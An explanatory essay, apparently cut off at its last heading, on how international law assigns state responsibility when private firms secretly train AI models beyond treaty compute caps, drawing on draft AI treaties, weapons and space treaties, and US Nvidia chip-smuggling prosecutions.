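# Private firms, deniability and state responsibility for covert AI training

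## How a firm can break an AI training limit, and why the state comes into it

A government may be responsible under international law when a private firm secretly trains an AI model beyond a treaty limit. No court has decided such a case. The general rules on state responsibility for private conduct are old and fairly settled, and most of the difficulty is in applying them to firms that can rent chips in one country through a company formed in another.

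The limit is a compute cap, which restricts by law how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations on a chip. Governments worry about what the finished model can do, and computation is only a proxy for that. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it a useful though imperfect proxy, because the most capable systems tend to come from the largest training runs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two other advantages, that computation is measurable and that only a small number of companies have enough of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, when it is too late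 for a limit on capability.

No compute cap is in force as of December 2026. The idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a longer draft with commentary on each article. They said the political will for it did not exist, and Scher and colleagues repeated this when the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Under some existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, training compute determines which models get extra scrutiny, but these laws do not forbid large training runs.

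### Whom a cap binds

A treaty binds the states that join it. The parties to the draft by Scher and colleagues are "The States concluding this Agreement", so a company cannot join. Firms come under the cap through national law. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control, outlines an agreement in which the United States and China make the commitment and each binds its own laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators by statute. Yet the firms do most of the training, and Belfield thinks that governing the frontier of AI means governing five to ten very large companies.

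The difference matters when a party wants to leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. The drafters try to discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to first give up or disable its large chip clusters, but they concede that such barriers are hard to create. They cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

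Breakout means breaking a limit openly, often after withdrawing from the treaty, and sneakout means breaking it in secret while claiming to comply. The distinction comes from the nuclear debate. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, Acton (2014) argued that Iran would almost certainly choose secrecy over a crash programme at inspected sites. According to Crisis Group, US intelligence had long held the same view. So even a state, which can do either, may prefer sneakout. A firm can only sneak out, because it has no treaty membership to give up, and if it trained openly above the cap, its government would have to stop it or join it in defying the treaty.

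A firm can conceal the work, move it or put someone else's name on it, and will probably do all three at once. It can use undeclared chips, or declared chips with a false description of the job. It can rent capacity in a country with a weak regulator. It can have the lease signed by a subsidiary or by a shell company, which has no real business of its own. Daley treats a clandestine cluster as a detection problem, and a run spread over several firms or jurisdictions as "an accounting and attribution problem". Better satellites help to find the cluster, but they don't help to decide which government should answer for it.

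Research on verification has focused on detection, and much of it assumes that the cheats are states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine major future projects as "state-involved efforts" and treat well-resourced governments as the main threat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* classifies methods partly by the access they need from "suspected non-compliant nations". Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two countries, where cheating means a country's "secret advance". Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider only technical feasibility, not legal and sovereignty frictions.

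Assuming that the cheater is a government is cautious for detection, since a method good enough to catch a government should usually catch a company too. The assumption works less well for deterrence. In Gan's model, a country holds back because its rival would resume its own development if it discovered a secret advance. That threat affects the government deciding whether to cheat. If a firm made the decision, the rival's response would fall on a government that may have had no part in it, or may at least claim that it had none.

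### Four positions a government may be in

When inspectors find a firm's covert training run, the firm's government will very likely say it did not know about it. A government can say this in quite different circumstances.

The government may have had reporting rules and people to enforce them, but been unable to discover the run because the firm lied and no measure that could reasonably be expected would have exposed it. It may have failed to look, either because it never asked its firms what they were training or because it didn't follow up on any of the warnings it received. It may have known about the run and tolerated it, perhaps because it wanted a stronger domestic model and a private firm was carrying the risk. Or it may have directed the run and used the firm's private status as cover.

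A government's denial that it knew about a firm's covert training run is true if it could not have known. The denial is also true, in a narrow sense, if the government did not look, but it is false if officials tolerated or ordered the run. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from the denial alone. Even if the denial is true, the government may still be in breach, because it may have had a duty to look.

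### Attribution, breach and due diligence

The basic rules come from the Articles on the responsibility of states, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal step that treats what a person or a firm did as the conduct of the state. Neither damage to another state nor intent to harm is generally required, although a particular treaty may require either.

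International law does not normally attribute a private firm's conduct to a state. The Commission notes that the law could, in theory, attribute to a state everything that its nationals and companies do. The law avoids this, partly to confine responsibility to the state as an organisation and partly to recognise that people act on their own account. The general rule therefore covers a state's own organs and those who act under their direction, instigation or control, though how much control is enough is disputed. A firm that exceeds the cap for its own profit falls outside the rule, even if it is incorporated in the state.

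The state can still be at fault for what it did or failed to do itself. In the Commission's example, a host state is not responsible, as such, for private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning in 1980 to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, relying on the "inaction" of the Iranian authorities. Earlier, in 1923, unknown attackers on Greek territory killed members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and arrest the criminal. The duty to pursue carries over to AI training, so a government that learns of a training run late,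 through no fault of its own, must still act on what it has learned.

A duty of due diligence requires the state to take the measures reasonably expected of it to prevent harm or violations by others. The state is responsible for its own failure to prevent or redress the violation, not for the private actor's conduct itself (Varga 2020, *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*).

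An assessor can build a case in two ways. The first is to attribute the training run to the state and show that the run broke a promise not to train. The second is to treat the run as the firm's own act and show that the regulator's inaction broke a promise to prevent such runs. Because a regulator is an organ of the state, its inaction is the state's conduct without further argument. The second case needs no evidence that anyone in government gave an order, so it is more practical for most private firms. However, it requires a duty to prevent, either in the treaty or elsewhere in international law.

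The law treats the four positions roughly as follows. A government that directed the run is responsible for it. A government that knew of the run and tolerated it is responsible for failing to act, and in many cases so is one that did not look. In the *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice found it sufficient that Albania "knew, or must have known" of the mines and warned nobody. A government that could not have known has usually breached no obligation, unless it promised a result rather than just an effort.

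A state cannot defend itself by arguing that its own law allowed the conduct. It also cannot avoid responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal entities, because international law treats the state as one. If an intelligence service hears of a covert training run and does not tell the AI regulator, the state cannot use the regulator's ignorance as a defence, because the intelligence service is also part of the state. The same conduct can be attributed to several states at once.

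### The example case

An invented case illustrates these rules. A firm based in state A (the home state) owns a subsidiary registered in state B (the state of registration). The subsidiary rents 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data centre in state C (the host state) and uses them for one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A bank owned by state A lent the money. State C has two inspectors for all the data centres on its territory. All three states are parties to a treaty that prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and nobody declared the run.

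The length of the run follows from the number of chips and their speed. An H100 can perform at most about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 × 10¹² operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the calculation assumes 40% of that peak:

4,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.3 million seconds ≈ 73 days

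At 30% utilisation the run would take about 98 days, and at 50% about 59. On the central estimate, the cluster passes the cap after a little over a week and then runs for more than two months, which gives anyone monitoring it a reasonable amount of time to notice.

The site would draw roughly 5 MW, at about 1.25 kW for each chip together with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten assume slightly less power per chip, 10 MW for about 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100), which would give 4 MW. They say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, so on either estimate satellites might miss this data centre.

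The example run is modest by the standards of the largest firms. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much. Belfield is right that only a few giants can afford frontier training, but a strict cap sits well below the frontier, so many more firms could afford to exceed it. The example run uses about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A state bank could lend that much without any minister knowing.

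Scher and colleagues anticipate a very similar case in their notes, in which a company, its employee and the chips that the employee runs from a distance are all in different jurisdictions. Under the article on banned research, they would require each state to prohibit and prevent its own part of the activity. That closes one gap, but each part can look innocent to local officials. Those in A could have seen a loan, those in B a company registration, and those in C a foreign customer with a large electricity bill.

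These facts are consistent with state A being in any of the four positions. The loan may have been a government order disguised as a commercial deal, or it may have been ordinary credit that nobody in government read about. State C's position is equally unclear. It may have had only two inspectors because the government preferred not to look, or because a poor country could not afford more.

### The questions, in order

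The treaty text comes first because it determines what can count as a breach. Ownership has to come before control. As the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal put it, in a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, attribution requires identifying "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". An assessor would then ask:

1. What did the treaty oblige each state to do about firms: refrain from training above the cap itself, or also prevent others from doing so?
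2. Who owns the subsidiary, and who actually used the chips?
3. Which of the three states had authority over the firm, the subsidiary or the site, and so a duty to act?
4. Did any state instruct, direct or control the firm closely enough for the run to count as its own act, and was the project a private business at all?
5. If the run remains the firm's own, what did each state know, and what should it have known?
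6. Did each state supervise its firms as well as one could reasonably expect, given its means?
7. How strong is the evidence for each of these answers, and who has to produce it?
8. What must the responsible state do now, what may other states do in response, and what happens to the firm?

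## What the treaty obliges a state to do about firms

Whether a government can plead ignorance of what its firms did depends first on what it promised. If the treaty obliges states to stop their firms, ignorance may excuse a government fully, partly or not at all, depending largely on the treaty's use of verbs such as "prohibit", "prevent", "permit" and "ensure".

### Promising a result or an effort

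An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, and the state breaches it if the outcome does not occur, however hard the state tried. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, which courts usually measure by due diligence. The difference matters most to a government that supervised its firms well but was still deceived by one of them.

The verb in an obligation is a poor guide to whether a state has promised an outcome or only its best efforts. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on cross-border harm from hazardous activities require "all appropriate measures to prevent" such harm. The Commission's commentary treats this as a duty of best efforts with no guarantee of success, even though "prevent" sounds like a promise of an outcome. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN Institute for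 Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites this duty as an obligation of conduct.

Even a duty to "ensure" may be only an obligation of conduct. A state that sponsors a company's deep-seabed mining must ensure that the company complies with its contract and the law of the sea, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's summary of its advisory opinion (ITLOS, 2011). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported that the tribunal's chamber had classed this duty as an obligation of conduct.

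An assessor who meets "prevent" or "ensure" in an AI treaty should assume a duty of effort unless the surrounding text indicates a stricter duty. The amount of effort required remains unsettled. The Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and according to UNIDIR, its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first report in April 2026 that there was a lack of clarity.

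### The 2025 draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues imposes several duties on each party. In Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The duty covering the state's own training is a plain obligation of result, but what the state owes with respect to firms depends on what "permit" means.

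The draft doesn't spell out what it means for a state to "permit" a training run under Article IV. A government could argue that it can't permit a run it doesn't know about, which would make the article nearly useless against a state that chose not to look. A rival could argue that a state permits every run it fails to stop. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same verb, and Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, read it as requiring states to be active, not passive. On that reading, which seems the most sensible for AI training too, a state that never looked is in breach, while one that looked properly and found nothing has a defence.

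Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of artificial superintelligence within its borders and jurisdictions. A state can't escape this duty by claiming that the firm was only building a commercial chatbot, because under Article II, AI development that breaks the Article IV limits without authorisation from the coalition's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The technical body can authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, but a firm that hid its run will not have sought authorisation. The duty to prevent therefore applies to the run whatever the firm intended. However, the presumption applies only to the project's purpose, not to whether the government knew of the run or whether the firm acted on the government's behalf.

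A party must report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, including runs by private entities within its jurisdiction. The cluster in the example case would pass that level in under two hours. The article makes no exception for runs the government hasn't heard of, so read literally, it would put the state in breach almost at once. That reading is less convincing in light of a later paragraph, which requires a party that "discovers" a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. The drafters evidently expected some runs to start without the government's knowledge. But a government can avoid triggering this later duty by avoiding discovery, and in that case the duty that matters is the duty to prevent.

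Under Article V, each party "ensures" that every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility. For smaller stocks, it makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. This contrast is a good argument for reading "ensures" as a promise of result here, despite the seabed opinion, because the drafters could have used "reasonable efforts" for large clusters too if they had wanted to require only effort.

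The drafters' own commentary is evidence against that reading. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A promise of result would put states in breach for missing clusters that the drafters doubt anyone can find. The example cluster has 4,000 chips, 250 times the limit, so state C could not plead that finding it was hopeless. If C never declared the data centre, the simplest claim against C is under Article V, because nobody would need to prove what the chips were computing.

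Each party must also create or empower a domestic agency under Article IX. This duty is useful to an assessor because it is easy to check whether the agency exists. However, the agency's listed tasks concern restricted research. It keeps in contact with researchers, penalises banned work and receives reports of accidental discoveries. The draft's ban on funding or hosting prohibited research and its rule on work split between countries are also in the research articles. Article IV has no equivalent clauses for large training runs, so the draft does not expressly cover a state-owned bank's loan for such a run unless the run also counts as prohibited research. This gap looks like an oversight, and the government of state A would certainly point to it.

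### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is looser on most of these points. Each party "undertakes to prohibit" civilian and military development of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. A government can claim to have done so once it passes a law, whether or not anyone obeys it.

Other articles partly fill this gap. A party must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, which is a duty of conduct, and must regulate developers whose activities under its jurisdiction could threaten security. It must also develop emergency plans that show it can detect and halt a dangerous training run, and test them regularly. The testing duty is underrated, because a state that never held a drill is in breach whether or not any firm has cheated, and would have trouble arguing later that it had been ready to act.

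The 2023 draft is the tougher of the two in one respect, because its duty to report begins when someone is "suspected" of developing highly dangerous AI, and the state must also investigate credible threats. A government that ignored a tip could not defend itself by saying it had discovered nothing. But the draft has no presumption about purpose, so the same government might say it suspected only an oversized commercial model, not highly dangerous AI.

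The definition of FLOP is a worse problem. The 2023 draft defines the term as 32-bit operations, while the example run, like much of modern training, uses 16-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the definition would leave most of the run uncounted, and the draft gives no conversion. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. A court would probably not accept that a run of 10²⁵ operations fell below a cap of 10²⁴ because of the number format, but a government that wanted to deny the breach could still make the argument.

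### What the weapons rules require

The Biological Weapons Convention deals separately with a state's own conduct and the conduct of others. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that Article I commits states never to develop or hold biological weapons themselves. Article IV covers everyone else, requiring each state to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". A state must actually pass the ban, but its duty to prevent violations is better understood as a duty of effort than of result. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system.

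Article I of the 2025 AI draft uses the same pair of verbs but omits "take any necessary measures to". The omission may be stylistic, but a lawyer for the accusing state would argue that a promise to "prevent" something commits a party to more than a promise to take measures to prevent it.

As Sims quotes it, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to ban people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from activities the convention prohibits, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The state must not permit those activities in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. If an AI treaty copied this clause, state A would need a law covering its own citizens who work on the cluster in state C, but not one covering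 what the parent company did there.

Each state must also designate a National Authority and tell the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention, what laws it has adopted. Few obligations of result are easier to meet, yet many states failed to meet them. By February 2003, nearly six years after the convention entered into force, 55% of parties had reported their laws, and only 28% had legislation covering all the key areas. Sims called this unacceptable and argued that "prohibition without enforcement is not enough". States may also sign an AI treaty and then not legislate, and if half of them are in breach, it is harder to treat any one state's missing law as a sign of bad faith.

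Unlike all of these, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) didn't need states to sign it. The Council, worried about terrorists and smugglers, adopted it under its binding powers. All states must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control exports, transit and financing, and refrain from giving such actors "any form of support". The resolution doesn't cover AI, but an AI clause could use similar wording. A ban on any form of support would make the state bank's loan a possible breach, although someone would still have to show that the bank's act was the state's.

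The resolution defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI treaty used a similar definition, a government that disowned a firm would confirm that the firm was a non-state actor, which the treaty would oblige it to control. If the government said it had authorised the firm, it would avoid that duty but admit its involvement in a training run that the cap forbids. The definition would therefore give a government in position A less protection than a ban on state training alone.

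### The Outer Space Treaty

The strictest precedent comes from space law. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs reprints in *International Space Law* (2025), states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

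Article VI was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted no private companies in space and the United States did not want to exclude them, so they settled on what *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) calls "private activity but public responsibility". On von der Dunk's account, Article VI departs from the general rule on private conduct by making the state answer for a private operator as it would for its own agency.

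Specialists do not all put it so strongly. In the short entries by Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar in *Responsibility in Space Law*, Mosteshar holds that the acts of non-governmental entities are attributed to the state, while Hobe describes the state's responsibility in terms of the duty to authorise and supervise private activities. The difference would matter a great deal to a government that had properly licensed and supervised an operator but had been lied to.

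The treaty also does not define "national activities". Von der Dunk describes three readings among experts: a state's national activities are those its nationals carry out, those involving objects it launched, or those under its jurisdiction. He uses a satellite sold in orbit to show the weakness of the launch reading, since the buyer operates the satellite but the buyer's state had no part in the launch. Rented chips raise the same difficulty because the company that runs the training job did not install the hardware. The jurisdiction reading fits later space instruments better. It may make several states responsible for one activity, but von der Dunk does not consider this a serious obstacle.

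Supporters of a strict AI treaty can cite the Outer Space Treaty, which 98 states had ratified by January 2008, including all the important spacefaring ones, but its strict responsibility for private activity carried little risk for states at the time. When the drafters agreed on Article VI, only a handful of governments could reach space, and even the United States expected no private operators soon. Firms already do most AI training, so a state that accepted the same rule for AI would be responsible for their conduct from the first day.

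The table sorts the duties that concern private actors. Most of the instruments contain both kinds of obligation, so labeling a whole treaty as one or the other is a mistake.

| Rule | Results required | Efforts required | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Legal ban; reports; domestic agency; arguably, all large clusters declared | Prevent, and not permit, training above the cap | Borders and jurisdiction |
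| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Legal ban; hardware reports; tested emergency plans | Appropriate enforcement; investigation of threats | Mainly jurisdiction |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Legal ban | Necessary measures to prevent | Territory, jurisdiction, control anywhere |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Criminal law; National Authority; notice of laws | Active prevention, on Sims's reading of "not permit" | Territory, jurisdiction, places under control; citizens abroad but not companies |
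| Resolution 1540 | Laws and controls in place | Effective enforcement | Non-state actors, with no stated territorial limit |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Authorisation; on the strict reading, compliance by private operators | Continuing supervision | "National activities", undefined |

### Three wordings applied to the example

Suppose the treaty in the example case contained only one of three clauses. As before, a firm based in A owns a subsidiary registered in B, and the subsidiary trains a model using 10²⁵ FLOP on chips in C.

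| Clause | State A (home) | State B (registration) | State C (host) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall not train above the cap" | No breach unless the run counts as A's own act | No breach | No breach |
| "Shall take appropriate measures to prevent training above the cap" | Breach if the duty reaches firms' work abroad and A neglected it | Breach only if B neglected checks it could reasonably have made | Probable breach, unless two inspectors were all it could manage |
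| "Bears responsibility for all training by its entities" | Breach if foreign subsidiaries count as A's entities | Breach | Probably no breach, since C's company only rented out the chips |

Under a "shall not train" obligation, a state promises only what it controls. Governments could sign it without building a large regulator, and a proven breach would be serious, since a state is unlikely to train a frontier model by accident. But the obligation doesn't cover private firms, which do most of the world's training. It also gives a government that wants a bigger model a reason to let a private company build it, because an accuser must then prove a link that the government and the company both have strong reasons to hide.

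A government that did not look for covert training breaches the clause on appropriate measures. What counts as appropriate depends partly on a state's resources. State C could argue that it is poor and asked for help, and Resolution 1540 does recognise that some states need assistance. The clause's weakness is that every case becomes an argument about what was reasonable, such as whether two inspectors were enough, whether they should have noticed a cluster that ran for 73 days, and whether State A should have required its firms to report what their subsidiaries were training. A government with good lawyers could dispute these questions for much longer than the training run lasted.

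The clause's scope matters as much as the standard of conduct it sets. If the duty covered only activity on a state's own territory, A and B would owe nothing, and C, which has the fewest resources, would carry the whole burden. If it covered only firms of the state's own nationality, A would have to supervise the parent and B the subsidiary, and C might have no duty even though the chips were on its territory. The Biological Weapons Convention lists territory, jurisdiction and control, which leaves fewer such gaps.

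The third clause, strict responsibility, removes the excuse of ignorance. An accuser would need to prove that the training run happened and that the state was connected to the firm, but not that any minister knew about it. Governments would also have a strong reason to supervise firms, since they would answer for every failure. Scher and colleagues offer the best argument for going this far. They made their Article I stronger than its nuclear counterpart because they think even one superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would be unacceptable. If they are right, the treaty should not excuse even honest failures.

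The objections are practical and, for a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, fairly strong. States may refuse to sign, especially those that host many foreign customers. A state that signs may take the blame for a run it had no real means of stopping. The clause also treats a government deceived by a firm the same as one that ordered the run, so other states would learn little from a finding of breach about whom to distrust. Strict responsibility may also discourage some governments from reporting a covert run they find late, because reporting it would mean admitting a breach. Under a duty of effort, they could report the run and show that they had acted properly.

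The example case also produces an odd result. B is automatically in breach, though its only link to the run is that it registered the company that did the training. C had the chips, the building and the inspectors, but is probably not in breach, because the company was not its own. A's position depends on whether "its entities" includes a company that its firm owns but another state registered. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty left the equivalent phrase undefined, and lawyers were still arguing about it more than forty years later.

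## Tracing who owns the chips

A duty to control firms is of little use until someone can identify which firm did the training and whose firm it is. Inspectors who find a cluster have a building, some hardware and the name of a tenant. They can then follow two trails, one to whoever bought the chips and one to whoever used them. If a firm trains on its own hardware, both trails lead to it. In the example case the subsidiary rents its chips, so the purchase trail ends at a data-centre company in state C that may have rented them out in good faith.

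### The records between a cluster and a person

A manufacturer can use a chip's serial number to look up its first buyer. For chips under export control, the seller usually also has an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the chips and where. Shipping papers name the consignee, the party that takes delivery.

The investigator then checks company registers. The consignee may be a subsidiary of another company, and its listed directors or shareholders may be nominees, who act for someone else under a private contract. The investigator therefore tries to identify the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and to find out where the money came from.

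| Record | What it shows | Where the trail usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sales record | First buyer, model, serial numbers | The buyer resells, and the manufacturer knows only its own customer |
| End-user statement | Who the buyer said would use the chips | The buyer wrote it and may have lied |
| Shipping and customs papers | Consignee, route, declared contents | The goods travel on from the consignee under new papers |
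| Lease and access logs | Tenant, and the accounts that ran the job | The tenant is a shell company or sublets |
| Company register | Directors, shareholders, parent company | A nominee, or a parent in a country that doesn't answer questions |
| Beneficial-ownership register | The natural person behind the company | Nobody checked the entry, or nobody owns enough to be listed |
| Bank records | Who paid, and from which account | The money came through an intermediary |

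Some of these records are more reliable than others. The buyer supplies the end-user statement and most of what is in the registers, so a dishonest buyer can make them agree. Banks and power companies keep records for their own purposes and have less reason to falsify them. Payment records are therefore probably the best evidence in the chain, but they are hard to get because a foreign bank will usually release them only through its own government.

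### The US smuggling cases

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its prosecutions of smugglers are the best public evidence of how well investigators can trace chips to their owners. These cases concern moving chips rather than training on them, but the investigators faced much the same problem as a treaty inspector would.

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, put the hardware in four of these cases at about $974 million. That figure is shakier than it looks. It matches the sum of four amounts that measure different things:

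| Case | Amount | What it measures | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa: Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | $3.89 million | Wire transfers received from China | Indictment, November 2025 |
| Houston: Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million | Chips exported, plus attempted exports | Guilty pleas, October 2025; two other men charged |
| New York: *United States v. Liaw* | $510 million | Servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
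| Los Angeles: Lui | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | Indictment, September 2026 |

Nobody can use these numbers to calculate the value of the chips that reached China. The Houston amount includes chips that may never have left the United States, and the New York amount covers only a small part of a scheme in which, prosecutors say, one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

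The last column matters more to an assessor than the amounts, because a complaint or an indictment is only an accusation, while a guilty plea admits the offence and leads to a conviction once the court accepts it. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty, and KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney in Houston described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case. In the New York case, the broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, denies the charges.

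Ward (2026) reports in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* that Sun's plea agreement obliges Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. The plea may therefore help prove the case against Liaw, though it does not prove it alone. Ward counts 14 defendants across five cases and mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The New York indictment names neither Super Micro nor Nvidia as a defendant.

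Even the smallest of these cases would matter under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The Tampa defendants allegedly got 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, a little under a third of an H100's, so the 400 chips equal about 126 H100s. That is nearly eight times the size at which states would have to declare a cluster under the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 40% utilisation, the chips would pass the cap in about 232 days.

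### Where the trail broke

The buyer's owners were easy to identify in the Tampa case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names the buyer as Janford Realtor, a Florida company that two of the defendants owned and controlled. Prosecutors call it a front, meaning a company whose apparent business conceals what it does or for whom it works, and say it never took part in a property deal. The announcement names both owners but no user in China. Knowing a company's beneficial owners, the people who control it and take its profits, does not establish whether it was buying for itself or for a customer.

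The alleged deception in the New York case involved the end-user statement and the consignee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that executives of a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers in the company's name, and that false records showed it as the end user. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. Because every document up to the consignee was consistent with an honest sale, an investigator who stopped there would have named the wrong user.

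A visit to the warehouse should have exposed this but allegedly didn't. The U.S. Department of Justice says the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and that some reappeared, with relabelled serial numbers, for a Commerce Department inspection. Ward reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, that would be nearly 17,000 chips, or four times the example cluster. Treaty inspectors could guard against this fairly easily by powering up a random sample, since a working data-centre chip reports its identifier electronically, which a replica can't do.

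The Los Angeles case shows the value of comparing the payer with the stated user. Greg Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, allegedly sent restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permissible users. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that, according to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies don't normally buy AI servers on that scale, so the payments alone were a reason to ask who the customer was.

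The money trail went further in the Houston case, where Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. KEDT adds that the senders included a logistics company in Hong Kong. These details identify a country and a business sector, but not a person.

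Another man charged in the Houston investigation, Benlin Yuan, ran the US subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Nobody hid the subsidiary's foreign ownership, but the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Yuan conspired with employees of two other companies, a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI firm, and helped find people to inspect the goods on the logistics firm's behalf. Tracing a firm to its known parent can therefore lead to the wrong company.

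### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in the New York case unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China. Prosecutors also say Shao financed the purchases, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Shao and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives, so a court may not test many of these allegations soon. Megaspeed is not a defendant in this indictment.

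Malaysia and Singapore are also looking into parts of this question. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November 2026 that Malaysia was investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had later left the country. Singapore had charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. Neither the investigation nor the charge establishes that the hardware went to China. As is typical, the evidence is split between countries. Malaysia can check what the subsidiary imported and whether it is still there, but the parent company is in Singapore and the manufacturer's records are in the United States. An investigator with access to evidence from only one country would see only an importer, a cloud company or a customer of the manufacturer.

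Tracing is also slow. The $510 million in servers allegedly moved in April and May 2025, and the alleged financier's name became public about 19 months later. By then the investigation had lasted more than a year, even with search powers, surveillance footage and a broker who was expected to cooperate. Since the example run takes only 73 days, ownership tracing can help to settle who was responsible for a run like that but is unlikely to stop it.

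### How easy it is to get an anonymous company

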